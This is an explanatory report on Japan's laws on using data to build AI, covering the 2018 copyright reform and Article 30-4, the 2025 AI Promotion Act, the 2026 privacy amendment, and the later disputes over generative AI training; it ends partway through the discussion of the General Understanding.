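# Japan's laws on data for AI, from the 2018 copyright reform to the 2026 privacy amendment

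## Why building AI raises questions of copyright and privacy in Japan

Between 2018 and 2026, Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed three laws relevant to what data people may use to build artificial intelligence (AI). A 2018 reform of the Copyright Act gave people more freedom to copy books, pictures, music and other works for computer analysis. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 made the research, development and use of AI a national policy. In 2026 the Diet amended the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), the country's general privacy law, so that organisations will be able to use some personal data for AI without the consent of the people it describes.

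Current AI systems learn from examples. A developer gathers a large body of text, images or recordings, and a program adjusts itself until it can predict the patterns they contain. Somebody wrote, drew or recorded most of these examples, so using them raises questions of copyright. Many also describe real people, which raises questions of privacy. The same document often raises both. A newspaper interview with a cancer patient, for example, is a copyright work and a record of the patient's medical history. A developer who has permission to use it under one law must still comply with the other.

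### One data set, from collection to model

Suppose a company in Osaka wants to build a chatbot that answers health questions in Japanese. It is considering public web pages and a hospital's patient records as sources.

A company building AI first collects web pages with a crawler, a program that visits them one after another and saves a copy of each to the company's servers. The *Copyright Act* (1970), in the government's English text on Japanese Law Translation, defines reproduction to cover printing, photography, copying and physical replication "in any other way", which is broad enough to include a file on a disk. The crawler also collects any facts about people on those pages, such as names, opinions or an account of someone's surgery.

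The hospital records raise more of a privacy question than a copyright one. Copyright protects creative expression, and a list of temperatures and doses has little or none. But medical records are among the most private documents, and the hospital would be giving them to another organisation.

Next the company cleans the data, using software to remove advertisements and duplicate pages, convert everything into one format and perhaps delete names. Each cleaned version is another copy of the works left in it. The company may then send the data to a contractor for labelling or supply it to another developer. SOFTIC, a Japanese foundation concerned with software and the law, lists examples from official guidance on Article 30-4, the provision that now permits copying for data analysis. The examples include both collecting data for an AI to learn from and supplying training data to a third party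 that develops AI. Copyright law thus treats collecting and supplying data much alike, while the APPI distinguishes sharply between them, as the hospital example will show.

The next step is training, in which a program reads the text in small pieces, makes temporary copies in the computer's memory, and adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. The finished model consists of those numbers and does not store the pages as files, although models can sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word.

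For this reason the legal status of a model is harder to settle than that of the saved pages. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), the independent regulator that enforces the APPI, asked for views on the question and summarised them in a 2025 paper on personal data policy, *個人情報等の取扱いに関係する政策の企画立案・実施の考え方について*. Most respondents saw no need to involve individuals, on the grounds that training leaves only parameters, which contain no personal information. Others wanted people to have a say in whether AI learns from information about them. Word-for-word repetition of training data casts some doubt on the majority's assumption that parameters contain no personal information.

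Once the chatbot is running, its answers may reproduce a copyrighted passage or reveal something about a real person. Such an answer may be unlawful even if training the model was legal.

### Copyright: a list of exceptions

Under Article 21 of the Copyright Act, the author of a work has the exclusive right to reproduce it. Other articles add exclusive rights to translate or adapt the work and to transmit it to the public, which includes putting it on the internet. Anyone else needs permission unless an exception applies.

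The exceptions are in Articles 30 to 50, and most cover a fairly specific situation. People may copy a work for personal or family use. They may quote published works in news reporting, criticism or study. Libraries may copy part of a book for a reader's research, and teachers may copy material for their classes. Some exceptions require payment. A textbook publisher, for example, may print a published work without permission but has to inform the author and pay compensation. Several exceptions do not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner".

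US copyright law has a general exception, fair use, in addition to its specific ones. A court decides whether a use was fair overall by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. An American AI developer can therefore defend a kind of copying that no legislator foresaw, while a Japanese developer has to find a listed exception that covers it. Before 2018 this caused complaints, because an act closely resembling a permitted one could still be formally illegal if the statute did not mention it.

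Japan considered and rejected an American-style clause. *著作権法の一部を改正する法律（平成30年改正）の概要* (Sawada, 2018), an overview of the reform by a lawyer then on secondment to the government's Agency for Cultural Affairs, sets out the advisory panel's reasoning. The panel found from questionnaires, interviews and published research that most Japanese companies care strongly about obeying the law, dislike litigation, and prefer a clear rule to a flexible one. An open-ended clause would therefore do little to encourage them.

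It might do more to encourage careless infringement, since many people did not understand copyright well. Rights holders (the authors, artists, publishers and others who own copyright) would then have had trouble defending themselves, because a lawsuit in Japan often costs more than it brings in. Japan has no statutory damages (fixed sums a court can award without proof of loss), and the losing side does not pay the winner's lawyers. The panel also doubted that courts, rather than the Diet, should decide how far copyright extends, and worried about vagueness in a law that carries criminal penalties.

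These arguments concern Japanese companies and courts, and they would apply to almost any use of copyrighted works. They led to a compromise that put broader exceptions on the list instead of adopting a general clause. One of these exceptions, Article 30-4, permits uses that do not aim at enjoying the thoughts or feelings a work expresses, and gives data analysis as an example.

### Privacy: when the APPI requires consent

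The APPI aims to protect individuals while recognising that personal information can help create new industries. It also applies to foreign companies that handle information about people in Japan in connection with offering them goods or services, according to PwC's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026).

Much depends on the kind of information. In Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2003), the English text of the law before the 2026 amendment, the main definitions are as follows:

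- Personal information is information about a living individual that can identify that person, either directly or through easy matching with other information. A signed restaurant review qualifies.
- Personal data is personal information that a business has compiled in a searchable database.
- Sensitive personal information covers race, creed, social status, medical history, criminal record and the fact of having been the victim of a crime, together with further items that the Cabinet specifies by order. Some lawyers translate the Japanese term more literally as "special care-required" information.

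The central requirement for ordinary personal information is a stated purpose. Article 17 requires a business to specify, as far as possible, what it will use the information for. Article 21 requires it to publish that purpose or notify the person, and if people supply the information themselves in a contract or on a form, it has to tell them the purpose beforehand. Article 20(1) forbids deception, but none of these rules requires consent.

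The Osaka company could therefore announce on its website that it gathers public web pages to train a language model, and then collect thousands of signed blog posts about jogging without the writers' consent. Japan never required consent for all AI training, so the 2026 amendment did not abolish such a requirement.

Consent is needed in narrower situations, such as a change of purpose. If a pharmacy chain collected addresses to deliver parcels, Article 18(1) bars it from using them for something unrelated unless the customers agree. It may revise the purpose without asking them only if the new purpose has an appreciable link to the old one.

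The rule is stricter for sensitive personal information, which Article 20(2) forbids a business to acquire without the person's prior consent. Consent is not required, for example, where another law provides for the acquisition, where somebody's life is at stake and consent is difficult to obtain, or where a university needs the information for research. Another exception covers information already made public by the person, a public authority or certain other bodies.

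This rule is hard to follow when a crawler collects the data. A company may collect a patient's post about her own illness on a public blog, but the exception for published information does not ordinarily apply if a neighbour wrote the post, and software cannot easily tell the two cases apart.

Article 27(1) also requires the person's prior consent for third-party provision, which means handing personal data to another organisation. The exceptions resemble those for sensitive information. This consent requirement is the main obstacle to the company obtaining the hospital's records. The APPI has an opt-out route, in which a business notifies the PPC and the people concerned and stops sharing their data on request, but sensitive personal information is not eligible for it. Even for other data, lawyers at Mori Hamada & Matsumoto report in Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) that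 the PPC does not readily accept a notification unless asking for consent is impractical and the other exceptions are hard to use.

Article 27(5) does not count contractors as third parties, so the hospital could hire the Osaka company to analyse the records on its behalf without asking patients for consent, provided that it supervised the work. But the company could not then use the records to build its own product, which is what it wants to do. The hospital could also alter the records so that nobody could identify a patient or restore the original information. The APPI allows businesses to share such anonymised information without consent if they meet the PPC's standards, although a table of test results is easier to anonymise than pages of doctors' notes.

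The 2026 amendment relaxes the consent rules for sensitive information and for providing data to third parties. It does this through an exception for certain data used only to produce statistics or comparable general results, including some AI models. This report calls it the statistics exception. The amendment's main provisions have not yet taken effect, so the older rules still apply.

### How a Japanese law is made and completed

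According to NIBEN Frontier (2025), the journal of a Tokyo bar association, the Cabinet introduces most of the bills that become law in Japan. A ministry or agency prepares the bill, often after an advisory council of academics, lawyers and other specialists has studied the problem. The council behind the 2018 copyright reform reported in April 2017, ten months before the Cabinet approved a bill. The PPC itself led the review for the 2026 privacy amendment. The review began in November 2023 and ended with the PPC's *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (2026), a statement of reform policy dated 9 January 2026.

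After the Cabinet approves a bill, it goes to the Diet, which consists of the House of Representatives (the lower house) and the House of Councillors (the upper house). In the house that receives it first, a committee examines the bill and votes, and then the full house votes. The other house repeats both steps. A bill normally becomes law once both houses have passed it, according to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau's *The law-making process*. Japan Health Policy NOW's *2.2 The Policy-making process* describes an exception in which the lower house can override the upper house with a two-thirds majority.

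The privacy amendment went through the usual legislative process. According to Watanabe (2026), *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告*, a law firm's newsletter on the new Act, the Cabinet approved the bill on 7 April 2026. The lower house's committee passed it on 21 May and the full house on 26 May. The upper house's committee passed it on 8 July, and it became law when the full upper house passed it on 10 July. Accounts that date the law to April give the date of Cabinet approval, not enactment.

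Committees often attach a supplementary resolution to a bill they pass, listing requests that the government has no legal duty to carry out. In 2026 the committees of both houses adopted resolutions of 14 items each, and Watanabe expects them to strongly influence the detailed rules.

The government promulgated, or officially published, the privacy amendment on 17 July 2026. It must promulgate a new law within 30 days of the Cabinet informing the Emperor, whose approval is a formality. Promulgation does not necessarily bring a law into force, and parts of the same law can take effect on different dates. For example, the government promulgated the copyright reform on 25 May 2018, but Article 30-4 took effect on 1 January 2019, and the provisions on digital teaching materials had to take effect within three years of promulgation.

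Much of the content may still be missing at this stage, because the APPI leaves some details to lower layers of rules. Below the Act are binding Cabinet orders and PPC rules, and below those are the PPC's guidelines and published answers to questions, which explain how it interprets the law. The statistics exception, for example, covers only activities that PPC rules identify as posing little risk to people's rights and interests, so nobody can know its exact limits from the Act alone. In August 2026 the PPC issued a draft overview of the matters that orders and rules still had to settle, listed on the government's e-Gov Data Portal as *資料1 個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則等で定める事項の全体像(案)について* (2026).

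The main dates for the three laws are these:

| Law | Cabinet approval | Enactment | Entry into force | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright Act reform | 23 February 2018 | 18 May 2018 | 1 January 2019 (Article 30-4) | Broadened the freedom to copy works for data analysis |
| AI Promotion Act | 28 February 2025 | 28 May 2025 | 4 June 2025 in part; 1 September 2025 in full | Made AI research, development and use a national policy |
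| APPI amendment | 7 April 2026 | 10 July 2026 | 17 January 2027 for some provisions; main provisions by 16 July 2028 | Will allow some uses of personal data for AI without consent, and adds financial penalties |

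## 2009 to 2018: how Japan came to allow copying for data analysis

Japan began to allow copying for computer analysis in 2009, nine years before the reform that produced the present Article 30-4. Tatsuhiro Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University, writes in *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan* that it was the first country in the world to adopt such an exception. He has called Japan a "Paradise for Machine learning" because of the exception. The 2018 reform expanded an existing freedom. Most of the debate before the reform was about whether Japan should adopt a general exception like American fair use.

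### The 2009 exception and its limits

The 2009 change grew out of concern that no Japanese copyright exception covered search engines, which copy web pages in bulk. In 2007 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry asked the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright policy, to amend the law. In June 2009 the Diet passed exceptions for search engines, for copies that computers and servers make automatically, and for data analysis. In its guidance on the 2018 reform, *デジタル化・ネットワーク化の進展に対応した柔軟な権利制限規定に関する基本的な考え方* (2019), the agency justified all these exceptions on the ground that such uses technically infringed copyright but did owners no unreasonable harm.

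The rule on data analysis was then Article 47-7 (a different rule has that number today). It allowed people to record works on a storage medium, or to adapt them, as far as necessary for analysis by computer. Analysis meant extracting elements such as words, sounds or images from a large body of material and comparing, classifying or otherwise statistically analysing them. Both companies and universities could rely on the article. It did not cover databases created for people who carry out data analysis, so copying those still required permission.

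As AI developed, industry complained of two weaknesses in the article. Takuya Akiyama, a former agency official who worked on both the 2009 and the 2018 amendments, describes them in *平成30年改正の概要と立法過程* (2019), his slides on the making of the reform. First, deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, can involve algebraic or geometric analysis, and companies feared that a court would not regard this as statistical. Second, the article allowed only recording and adapting, so a company that had assembled training data could not supply it to anyone else.

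STORIA's *Evolving Paradise for Machine Learning*, by the lawyer Taichi Kakinuma, explains how the 2009 rule worked in practice. A company could legally collect works and use them to train a model if it did everything itself. But it infringed copyright if it sold a training data set to the public or posted it online, whether it had prepared the set for others or had already used it for its own model. Sharing the set with other members of a consortium was also infringement. Companies often buy labelled data from specialists, and the 2009 rule did not protect those specialists.

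### The campaign for "Japanese fair use"

While the Diet was adding these specific exceptions, there was also a debate about a general one, which *The Flexible Copyright Exception for 'Non-Enjoyment' Purposes* (Ueno, 2021) dates to 2007. Supporters of a general exception argued that legislators could not keep up with technology by adding one narrow article after another. The government's intellectual property programme for 2009 called for such an exception, a "Japanese version" of fair use.

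In January 2011, the advisory council on copyright responded with a more limited proposal, identifying three kinds of use that did owners no particular harm: incidental use of a work, use in the course of an otherwise lawful use, and use in which nobody enjoys what the work expresses. The third is the idea behind today's Article 30-4, but it was dropped during drafting in 2012. At a Meiji University symposium, *平成30年著作権法改正の評価と課題* (2019), Satoshi Ikemura, a lawyer who was working at the agency at the time, said that an early draft closely resembled the later Article 30-4. He said that when he took it to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets the wording of government bills, officials sent it back on the spot as obviously impossible. The article that passed in 2012 covered only tests to develop technology for recording or otherwise using works, or to put it into practical use. Critics called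 the result a gutted version of fair use.

The list went on growing. By August 2017 it ran to 34 articles, as Okumura (2017), in *著作権法制の明日*, counted them.

Supporters of a general exception often cited the fate of Japan's search engines. In the late 1990s Japan had several, including goo, which started in 1997. Google's Japanese version followed in 2000. Yahoo! JAPAN switched from goo's technology to Google's in 2001, and goo adopted Google's in 2003. Many people blamed copyright law, which they said had forced Japanese firms to ask each website's permission before copying its pages. The advisory council found that this was mistaken, because Japanese search engines had also copied pages without asking. It could not rule out that the lack of an exception had some effect, but found no good reason to attribute Google's success to it. Naoya Bessho, an executive at Yahoo! JAPAN, thought Japanese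 companies had failed to foresee how search advertising would pay for better technology. The history is poor evidence that looser copyright rules would have produced a Japanese rival to Google, and it is a reason for caution about similar claims for AI.

### From 112 requests to a compromise

In July 2015 the agency asked the public which uses of copyrighted works the law was obstructing. It received 112 submissions from technology companies, libraries, disability groups, individuals and others. The electronics industry association JEITA had already proposed flexible exceptions for services that use "big data" and other online information, and for services that help people make private copies (Sakakibara, 2015, *著作権分科会に提出した活用ビジネス12の具体例と柔軟性のある規定の提案*).

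The council gave priority to several needs, including copying inside computer systems, reverse engineering of software, search services, and data analysis services such as plagiarism checkers, which compare a student's essay with a large stock of published papers and display the matching passages. It also gave priority to translation services, but the reform did not deal with them, according to Maeda (2019), slides by a law professor at Kobe University.

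In April 2016 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's policy council called for flexible copyright exceptions that listed purposes such as news reporting, research and innovation, to keep the law clear. In its 2016 programme, the government asked officials to work towards a bill for the next ordinary Diet session. The 2017 programme, quoted in a council paper on future copyright issues, opened with plans to strengthen Japanese industry through greater use of data and AI. AI was therefore one of the government's reasons for the reform by 2017, although the campaign for a general exception had begun a decade earlier for other reasons.

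The council's case against a general clause relied partly on a survey of listed companies. According to Akiyama's slides, 37% of those that answered would start a new business only if they were certain it was legal, and another 44% only if it was very likely to be legal. When asked which style of legislation would make it easier to start a new business, about 69% chose a rule that names permitted services and also covers equivalent ones. Only 17% chose a rule that gives abstract factors to weigh, as fair use does.

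Only 469 of the 3,693 companies surveyed replied, and a survey of listed companies leaves out most start-ups, which may be more willing to take legal risks. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents also thought that a flexible rule would help the law keep up with the times. Still, Article 30-4 is close to the style of rule that companies liked best, since it gives examples and then extends to similar cases.

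In its April 2017 report, the council proposed wording exceptions more broadly the less they could harm copyright owners. Uses that normally do an owner no harm would get a broadly worded exception, and the council put data analysis for AI in this group. Uses that do slight harm, such as showing a few lines of a book in search results, would get a somewhat narrower one. For uses that compete with sales of the work but serve a public purpose, such as education or news reporting, the Diet would continue to set the limits for each purpose.

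### What rights holders opposed

Rights holders objected during these years, mainly to a general clause. Akiyama's slides collect positions from the 2015 submissions and from public comments on the council's interim report, which came before the final report of April 2017.

| Position | Organisations | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Wary of a very flexible exception | Associations of record companies, magazine and book publishers, writers, performers, newspapers and foreign film studios, and the music rights society JASRAC | More infringement through ignorance or bluff; lawsuits cost too much; courts should not write the rules |
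| In favour of the council's compromise | Keidanren (the main business federation), the Japan Intellectual Property Association, the bar federation, commercial broadcasters, Fujitsu, Yahoo! JAPAN | Balance between clear rules and room for new services |
| In favour of a general exception | The Japan Association of New Economy, drug manufacturers, an internet users' group | Nobody can predict future uses |

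Some organisations belong in more than one row. JEITA welcomed the compromise and wanted talks on a general exception to continue. A software copyright association opposed a general clause and supported the compromise.

The record companies argued that the more abstract an exception was, the more often infringers would insist they had done nothing wrong, leaving rights holders to choose between an expensive lawsuit and giving up. Their association reported spending about 100 million yen a year on fighting infringement and recovering about 3 million in damages and similar payments. The film companies' association objected that letting judges make rules after the event did not suit Japan's legal system.

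None of the objections quoted in the slides concerns AI training or data analysis. In a January 2019 lecture, Akiyama said the owners disliked fair use but did not reject the government's plan. Akiyama had helped produce the plan and so had a reason to stress agreement, but the comments support that summary. The owners opposed a proposal that the council had already decided not to adopt.

Data analysis caused little trouble partly because of the examples people had in mind. The agency illustrated deep learning with a program that studies many pictures and learns to recognise a cat, which does not compete with photographers. Specialists knew that AI could also imitate artists. In the lecture, Akiyama mentioned a new painting in the style of Rembrandt and an app that made pictures resembling *Your Name*, an animated film by Makoto Shinkai. Ueno said at the symposium that the app's results contained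 parts of Shinkai's skies. But these were curiosities in 2018, and the mass protests by illustrators and other creators came in 2023, after generative AI had become widely available.

Rights holders fought harder over the bill's provisions for schools. Besides the flexible exceptions, the bill dealt with digital teaching materials, access for disabled readers, and archives. Teachers could already copy works for their classes without permission or payment, and the bill would let them send works to pupils online as well. Rights holders wanted payment for both the online transmissions and the copying that had been free, which schools and other users resisted. The agency defended payment in *教育の情報化の推進に係る著作権制度の改正について* (2018), arguing that education's public value did not justify taking one kind of private property without payment, and that Britain, Germany, France and Australia also compensated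 rights holders. In the end, the bill required payment for the newly permitted transmissions and kept ordinary classroom copying free.

Copyright owners obtained payment for the use of their works in online teaching and avoided a general fair use clause. They also obtained a proviso in each flexible exception that withdraws permission where a use would unreasonably prejudice their interests. Sawada explains that the drafters added the proviso because new technology might lead to unforeseen uses and because works are sold in many different markets.

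### The bill in the Diet

The Cabinet sent the bill to the Diet in February 2018. The lower house's committee questioned the government on 6 April, heard outside witnesses on 11 April and approved the bill on 13 April. The full lower house passed it on 17 April. The upper house's committee heard witnesses on 15 May and approved the bill on 17 May, and the full upper house passed it into law on 18 May. Both houses passed it by majority vote.

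Some members asked whether industry could manage without fair use. Keidanren's witness, Yoshimura, told the upper house's committee that the bill was very reasonable and suited Japan's circumstances. He said it would let companies develop AI, where Japan was behind, without worrying about copyright. His testimony shows that large companies wanted the bill and expected it to help, but it isn't evidence that the law later did so.

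Foreign campaigners also presented the reform as AI policy. EARE's *Japan amends its copyright legislation to meet future demands in AI* (2018) linked the reform to Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's growth strategy and to competition from China. EARE lobbies for data-mining exceptions in Europe and published the article nine days before a European Parliament vote on copyright, so it had reason to play down the parts of the bill on schools, disability and archives.

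The broad wording left much to interpretation. According to Matsuda's *平成30年著作権法改正・柔軟な権利制限規定概要と電子出版業務* (2018), the government, the Diet and the council all thought guidelines would be needed. The agency published its guidance, which does not bind courts, in October 2019, almost ten months after Article 30-4 took effect.

### How Article 30-4 works

Article 30-4 permits anyone to use a work for a "non-enjoyment purpose", meaning one that is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings the work expresses nor to let someone else enjoy them. The agency started from a dictionary definition of the Japanese word for enjoyment, *kyōju*, which means to receive and savour something of spiritual or material value. It explained that, in law, enjoyment depends on whether the act is aimed at satisfying somebody's intellectual or emotional needs through seeing, hearing or otherwise experiencing the work. Reading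 a novel for pleasure clearly counts, and so does reading a textbook to learn from it.

Under the agency's guidance, a person's purpose is judged by how they used the work and what led up to it, as well as by their own account. Suppose a company says it is developing technology for making films that move audiences, and invites a large audience to a test screening. The audience would enjoy the film, so Article 30-4 would not apply. As SOFTIC notes in its summary of the guidance, the article does not apply if enjoyment is any part of the purpose, even a secondary one. In 2024 the General Understanding applied this rule to generative AI, which led to further dispute.

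The phrase "thoughts or sentiments" can mislead, because copyright protects the way a work expresses ideas, not the ideas. Akiyama told the symposium that the drafters had followed the Act's definition of a work, and that the phrase refers to a work's expression. A researcher may copy detective novels to find out which tricks their plots depend on, even though those tricks are the authors' ideas.

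The article then lists three cases in which the purpose is normally not enjoyment:

- testing to develop technology for recording or otherwise using works, or to put it into practical use;
- data analysis;
- computer processing, or other use, in which no human perceives what the work expresses.

These are examples, and a use that resembles none of them can still qualify. Reverse engineering, which means studying existing software to see how it works, is permitted on this basis.

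The definition of *data analysis* is almost the same as in 2009. It still refers to many works or a large volume of other data, but the Diet deleted the word "statistical", which removed the doubt about deep learning. The English text on Japanese Law Translation still contains "statistical", but STORIA's translation leaves it out, and Koji Okumura, a law professor at Keio University, told the symposium that the word belonged to the old text.

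Speakers at the symposium discussed whether the definition covered a difficult case described by Kensaku Fukui, a lawyer. In his example, a program studies a single photograph of flames and then redraws a picture of a hummingbird as if it were on fire. One photograph hardly seems like a large volume of data, but Okumura said it might be, since a computer examines it pixel by pixel. Takeshi Maeda thought this did not matter, because the general wording would cover the use anyway, provided that the new picture did not resemble the flames. Ueno agreed that a single work could qualify, but warned that there could be problems if creative features of the photograph survived in the result.

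The enjoyment test requires much judgment when people rather than machines are listening, and the panel could not agree on how it applied to music schools. Fukui argued that a lesson differs from listening for pleasure because a musician practises a song to bring it to an audience. Ikemura replied that schools choose pop songs over copyright-free classical pieces because pupils enjoy them. Akiyama added that wanting to perform for others does not rule out a purpose of enjoyment.

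If the purpose qualifies, a person may use the work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary". The words "in any way" are the biggest change from the 2009 rule, which covered only recording and adapting. They extend the permission to supplying copies to others and sending them over the internet. The words "to the extent considered necessary" limit the permission. For example, a developer training an image classifier normally needs complete pictures but does not need to display them to visitors on its website.

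Article 30-4 does not distinguish between companies and universities, or between commercial and other purposes. It contains no opt-out, so an author cannot remove the permission by writing "no AI training" on a website. It also does not require the user to have obtained the work lawfully. Ueno regards the Japanese exception as stronger than those of other countries for these reasons.

Two other articles stop people from using Article 30-4 to acquire works for enjoyment. The present Article 47-7 allows someone to transfer copies made for analysis to the public, but not for enjoyment. Under Article 49, anyone who later uses such a copy to enjoy the work, or to let others enjoy it, counts as having reproduced it and needs the owner's permission.

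### The theory that copyright protects enjoyment

The line at enjoyment comes from a theory about what copyright is for. In a 2017 passage quoted by Maeda, the council wrote that a work's economic value rests on what audiences pay in the hope of satisfying their intellectual or emotional needs. People buy a novel, for example, to read it. Copying and broadcasting matter because they bring the work to such people, and the author can charge for both. Nakaoka, the agency's deputy commissioner, told the lower house's committee that the Act aims to secure the chance of payment in this ordinary market.

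A machine that extracts patterns from a novel therefore takes nothing the Act was designed to protect, since nobody has read the novel without paying. On this view, Article 30-4 takes no income from authors, because uses without enjoyment lie outside the proper scope of copyright. Akiyama said at the symposium that the article largely confirmed what most people would already accept, that nobody needs to enforce copyright against such uses.

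The theory is easier to accept for a cache file than for a commercial AI model. Kakinuma acknowledges in STORIA's article that a work can also be worth money to someone who wants to analyse it or develop AI with it. Under the theory, copyright does not reserve this value to the author. This is a choice about who should benefit from a new use, and it costs authors little as long as few developers would pay for training material. Once a market for such material exists, an author can lose income even if nobody has enjoyed the work for free.

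### The proviso and databases sold for analysis

The proviso at the end of Article 30-4 excludes uses that would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. Whether a use does so depends on the nature or purpose of the work and the circumstances of the use, but the article gives no examples.

The old Article 47-7 had expressly excluded databases made for data analysis, and the new text did not mention them. According to STORIA, Nakaoka, speaking for the government, told the lower house's committee on 6 April 2018 that copying such a database would fall under the proviso and so still require permission. Otherwise, a publisher that sells a database for machine analysis would lose its customers, since they could copy it for free.

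Kakinuma expected the proviso to matter little except for such databases. If an owner's "interests" mean payment for enjoyment of the work, a use for other purposes will rarely harm them. As an exception, Kakinuma described a company that scans all of one author's comics and sells the plain digital copies as a "training dataset" for drawing characters in that style, since buyers could also read the comics.

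This narrow reading is hard to reconcile with Nakaoka's answer. People don't read a database of labelled sentences for pleasure, and its publisher earns money from analysts. By protecting it, the government accepted that an owner's interests can include income from data analysis, at least where the owner created the product for that purpose. The government did not settle what should happen when a newspaper or photo agency begins to sell analysts material it first produced for people to read or view, and that question became important after 2023.

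### Articles 47-4 and 47-5

The reform introduced two other flexible exceptions alongside Article 30-4. One of them, Article 47-4, combined four of the older exceptions and covers copies that computers make to run smoothly or recover from faults, such as caches and backups. The drafters deleted the old articles because, if a narrow rule had remained beside a broad one, courts might have concluded that anything the narrow rule omitted was illegal.

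Article 47-5 lets a search or data analysis service show small parts of works along with its results, such as a few lines of a book that contain the searcher's keyword. Whether a part is small enough depends on factors such as its length, its share of the whole work and how accurately the service displays it. The exception applies only to works already available to the public. The service must also meet standards set by Cabinet order, and may not show a work if it knows that the work was made available illegally. The article also has its own proviso. Its permission is narrower than that of Article 30-4 because people might enjoy the extracts, so a company may analyse a million books but show only a few lines of each.

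### A million photographs, before and after

Suppose a firm copies a million photographs from public websites without asking the photographers. Its staff label each one with the object it shows, such as "cat" or "bicycle". The firm uses the labelled set to train a classifier, a program that names the object in a new picture, and then sells the set to another developer.

Before 2019, Article 47-7 allowed the firm to copy, crop and resize the photographs for its own data analysis, though a cautious lawyer might have questioned whether deep learning counted as "statistical" analysis. Running the classifier would have raised little legal difficulty, because it gives users words, not photographs. Selling the labelled photographs was illegal because the firm had permission to record and adapt them but not to pass them on to the public. The buyer could have copied the same photographs from the same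 websites for its own analysis, but it would have had to collect and label them again.

Article 30-4, in force since 1 January 2019, covers the whole sequence and removes the doubt about deep learning. The firm may use the photographs in any way necessary for analysis, including supplying them to another AI developer. STORIA considers that the firm may also put a few of the photographs on its sales page as samples under Article 47-5, if the use is minor.

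Whether the exception applies still depends on what the parties do with the set. If the firm advertised it as a collection of beautiful pictures to look at, it would be supplying them for enjoyment and would need the copyright holders' permission. If the buyer trained a model and then printed the best photographs as posters, the buyer would infringe copyright under Article 49.

If the firm had copied a labelled database that a photo agency sells to AI developers, instead of collecting pictures from ordinary websites, the old article would not have allowed the copying and, on the government's reading, the new proviso would forbid it. If the pictures show recognisable people, the firm also has to comply with the APPI.

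The firm owes the photographers nothing for a permitted use under either version of the law. The same bill that gave authors compensation when teachers send their works to pupils online gave them none for data analysis.

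## 2023 to 2026: the dispute over generative AI and copyright

Training a classifier and training a generative model on the same photographs are both data analysis. The classifier only names the object in a photograph, but the generative model can make new photographs and take business from the people whose work it was trained on. A travel company that needs a picture of a bicycle, for example, may use the model instead of paying a photographer.

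Hobbyists can also fine-tune an image model, giving a finished model further training on a small set of examples so that it draws one character or imitates one illustrator. An early dispute came in August 2022, when the company Radius5 launched mimic, a service that learned from uploaded drawings and produced pictures with similar features. Illustrators objected that strangers could upload their work, and Radius5 suspended the service the next day.

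### What rights holders asked for

Creators and publishers began to campaign over Article 30-4 in 2023. In April a group of illustrators and other creators called on the government to make developers obtain permission before training on their work. In July the music rights society JASRAC argued that letting commercial AI developers use works freely would condone free-riding on creators' labour. In August the associations of newspapers, magazine publishers, book publishers and photographers issued a joint statement complaining that the scope of the proviso was unclear and asking for talks on stronger protection.

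The newspaper association went further in July 2024, after search companies had begun answering questions with summaries of news articles. It said these services were likely to infringe copyright and called for changes to the law.

A public comment summarised in the Cabinet Secretariat's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第12回）* (2026), the minutes of a government panel on AI and intellectual property, said many creators were closing social media accounts or deleting posts to keep their work out of training data. The commenter thought it unreasonable for people to have to do this on platforms meant for expression.

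### The claim that Japan had freed all training from copyright

In the spring of 2023, English-language websites reported that Japan had declared that copyright did not apply to AI training. The reports stemmed from an exchange in a lower house committee on 24 April. Takashi Kii, an opposition member who wanted more protection for creators, asked the education minister, Keiko Nagaoka, about the current law. Nagaoka replied that people could use works for data analysis, whether for profit or not, even if their copies came from an illegal site.

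The minister was describing a provision that had been in force for four years, and announced no new policy. The reports also left out the enjoyment test and the proviso. Ueno stresses that his phrase "paradise for machine learning" refers to training and does not mean that a model's output may infringe copyright.

Still, the reports were right that Japan allows most training without permission or payment. The dispute since then has been about the exceptions to that rule.

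### How the General Understanding came about

In June 2023 the government called for clearer answers on AI and copyright in its intellectual property programme. A legal subcommittee of the Cultural Council, which advises the Agency for Cultural Affairs, met seven times between July 2023 and February 2024. It received 24,938 public comments on its draft, 73 of them from organisations, and published the General Understanding on 15 March 2024.

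The document sets out how the subcommittee read the existing law. It does not bind courts, and its cover describes it as the subcommittee's view at the time of publication. Ueno was a member and has published a detailed account of the drafting. He argued there for keeping the exception broad, so his account is well informed but not neutral.

### Training with mixed purposes

The subcommittee's central conclusion was that Article 30-4 does not apply when the use of a work has a purpose of enjoyment as well as data analysis. In its main example, fine-tuning, someone who copies works to train an existing model further needs permission if they intend the model to output all or part of the protected expression in those works. It added that further training on a small amount of data may sometimes fall outside the article even without that intention.

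Suppose a developer trains a general image model on 50 million pictures from public websites, including 200 drawings of a fox detective by one illustrator. Article 30-4 normally permits this copying because the developer wants a model that can draw whatever customers ask for and has no particular interest in the fox. A second developer then trains the finished model further on the same 200 drawings so that customers can make new pictures of the fox. This developer needs permission because it intends to reproduce what the illustrator created.

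Few developers will admit to such an intention, so the subcommittee considered what a court could infer from a model's outputs. Occasional overlap with a work in the training data does not ordinarily show, by itself, that the developer had a purpose of enjoyment. If overlap occurs "remarkably frequently", it may be one factor pointing to such a purpose. The subcommittee added "remarkably" after Ueno objected that without it, the December 2023 draft might lead businesses to believe they had to prevent frequent resemblances to keep the protection of Article 30-4.

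Some specialists think this reading makes the exception too narrow. Yasuyuki Echi, a copyright scholar, and Makiko Takabe, a former chief judge of the Intellectual Property High Court, point out that the article lists data analysis as an example of use without enjoyment. They argue that any use for data analysis therefore satisfies the main condition, whatever else the developer hopes to achieve.

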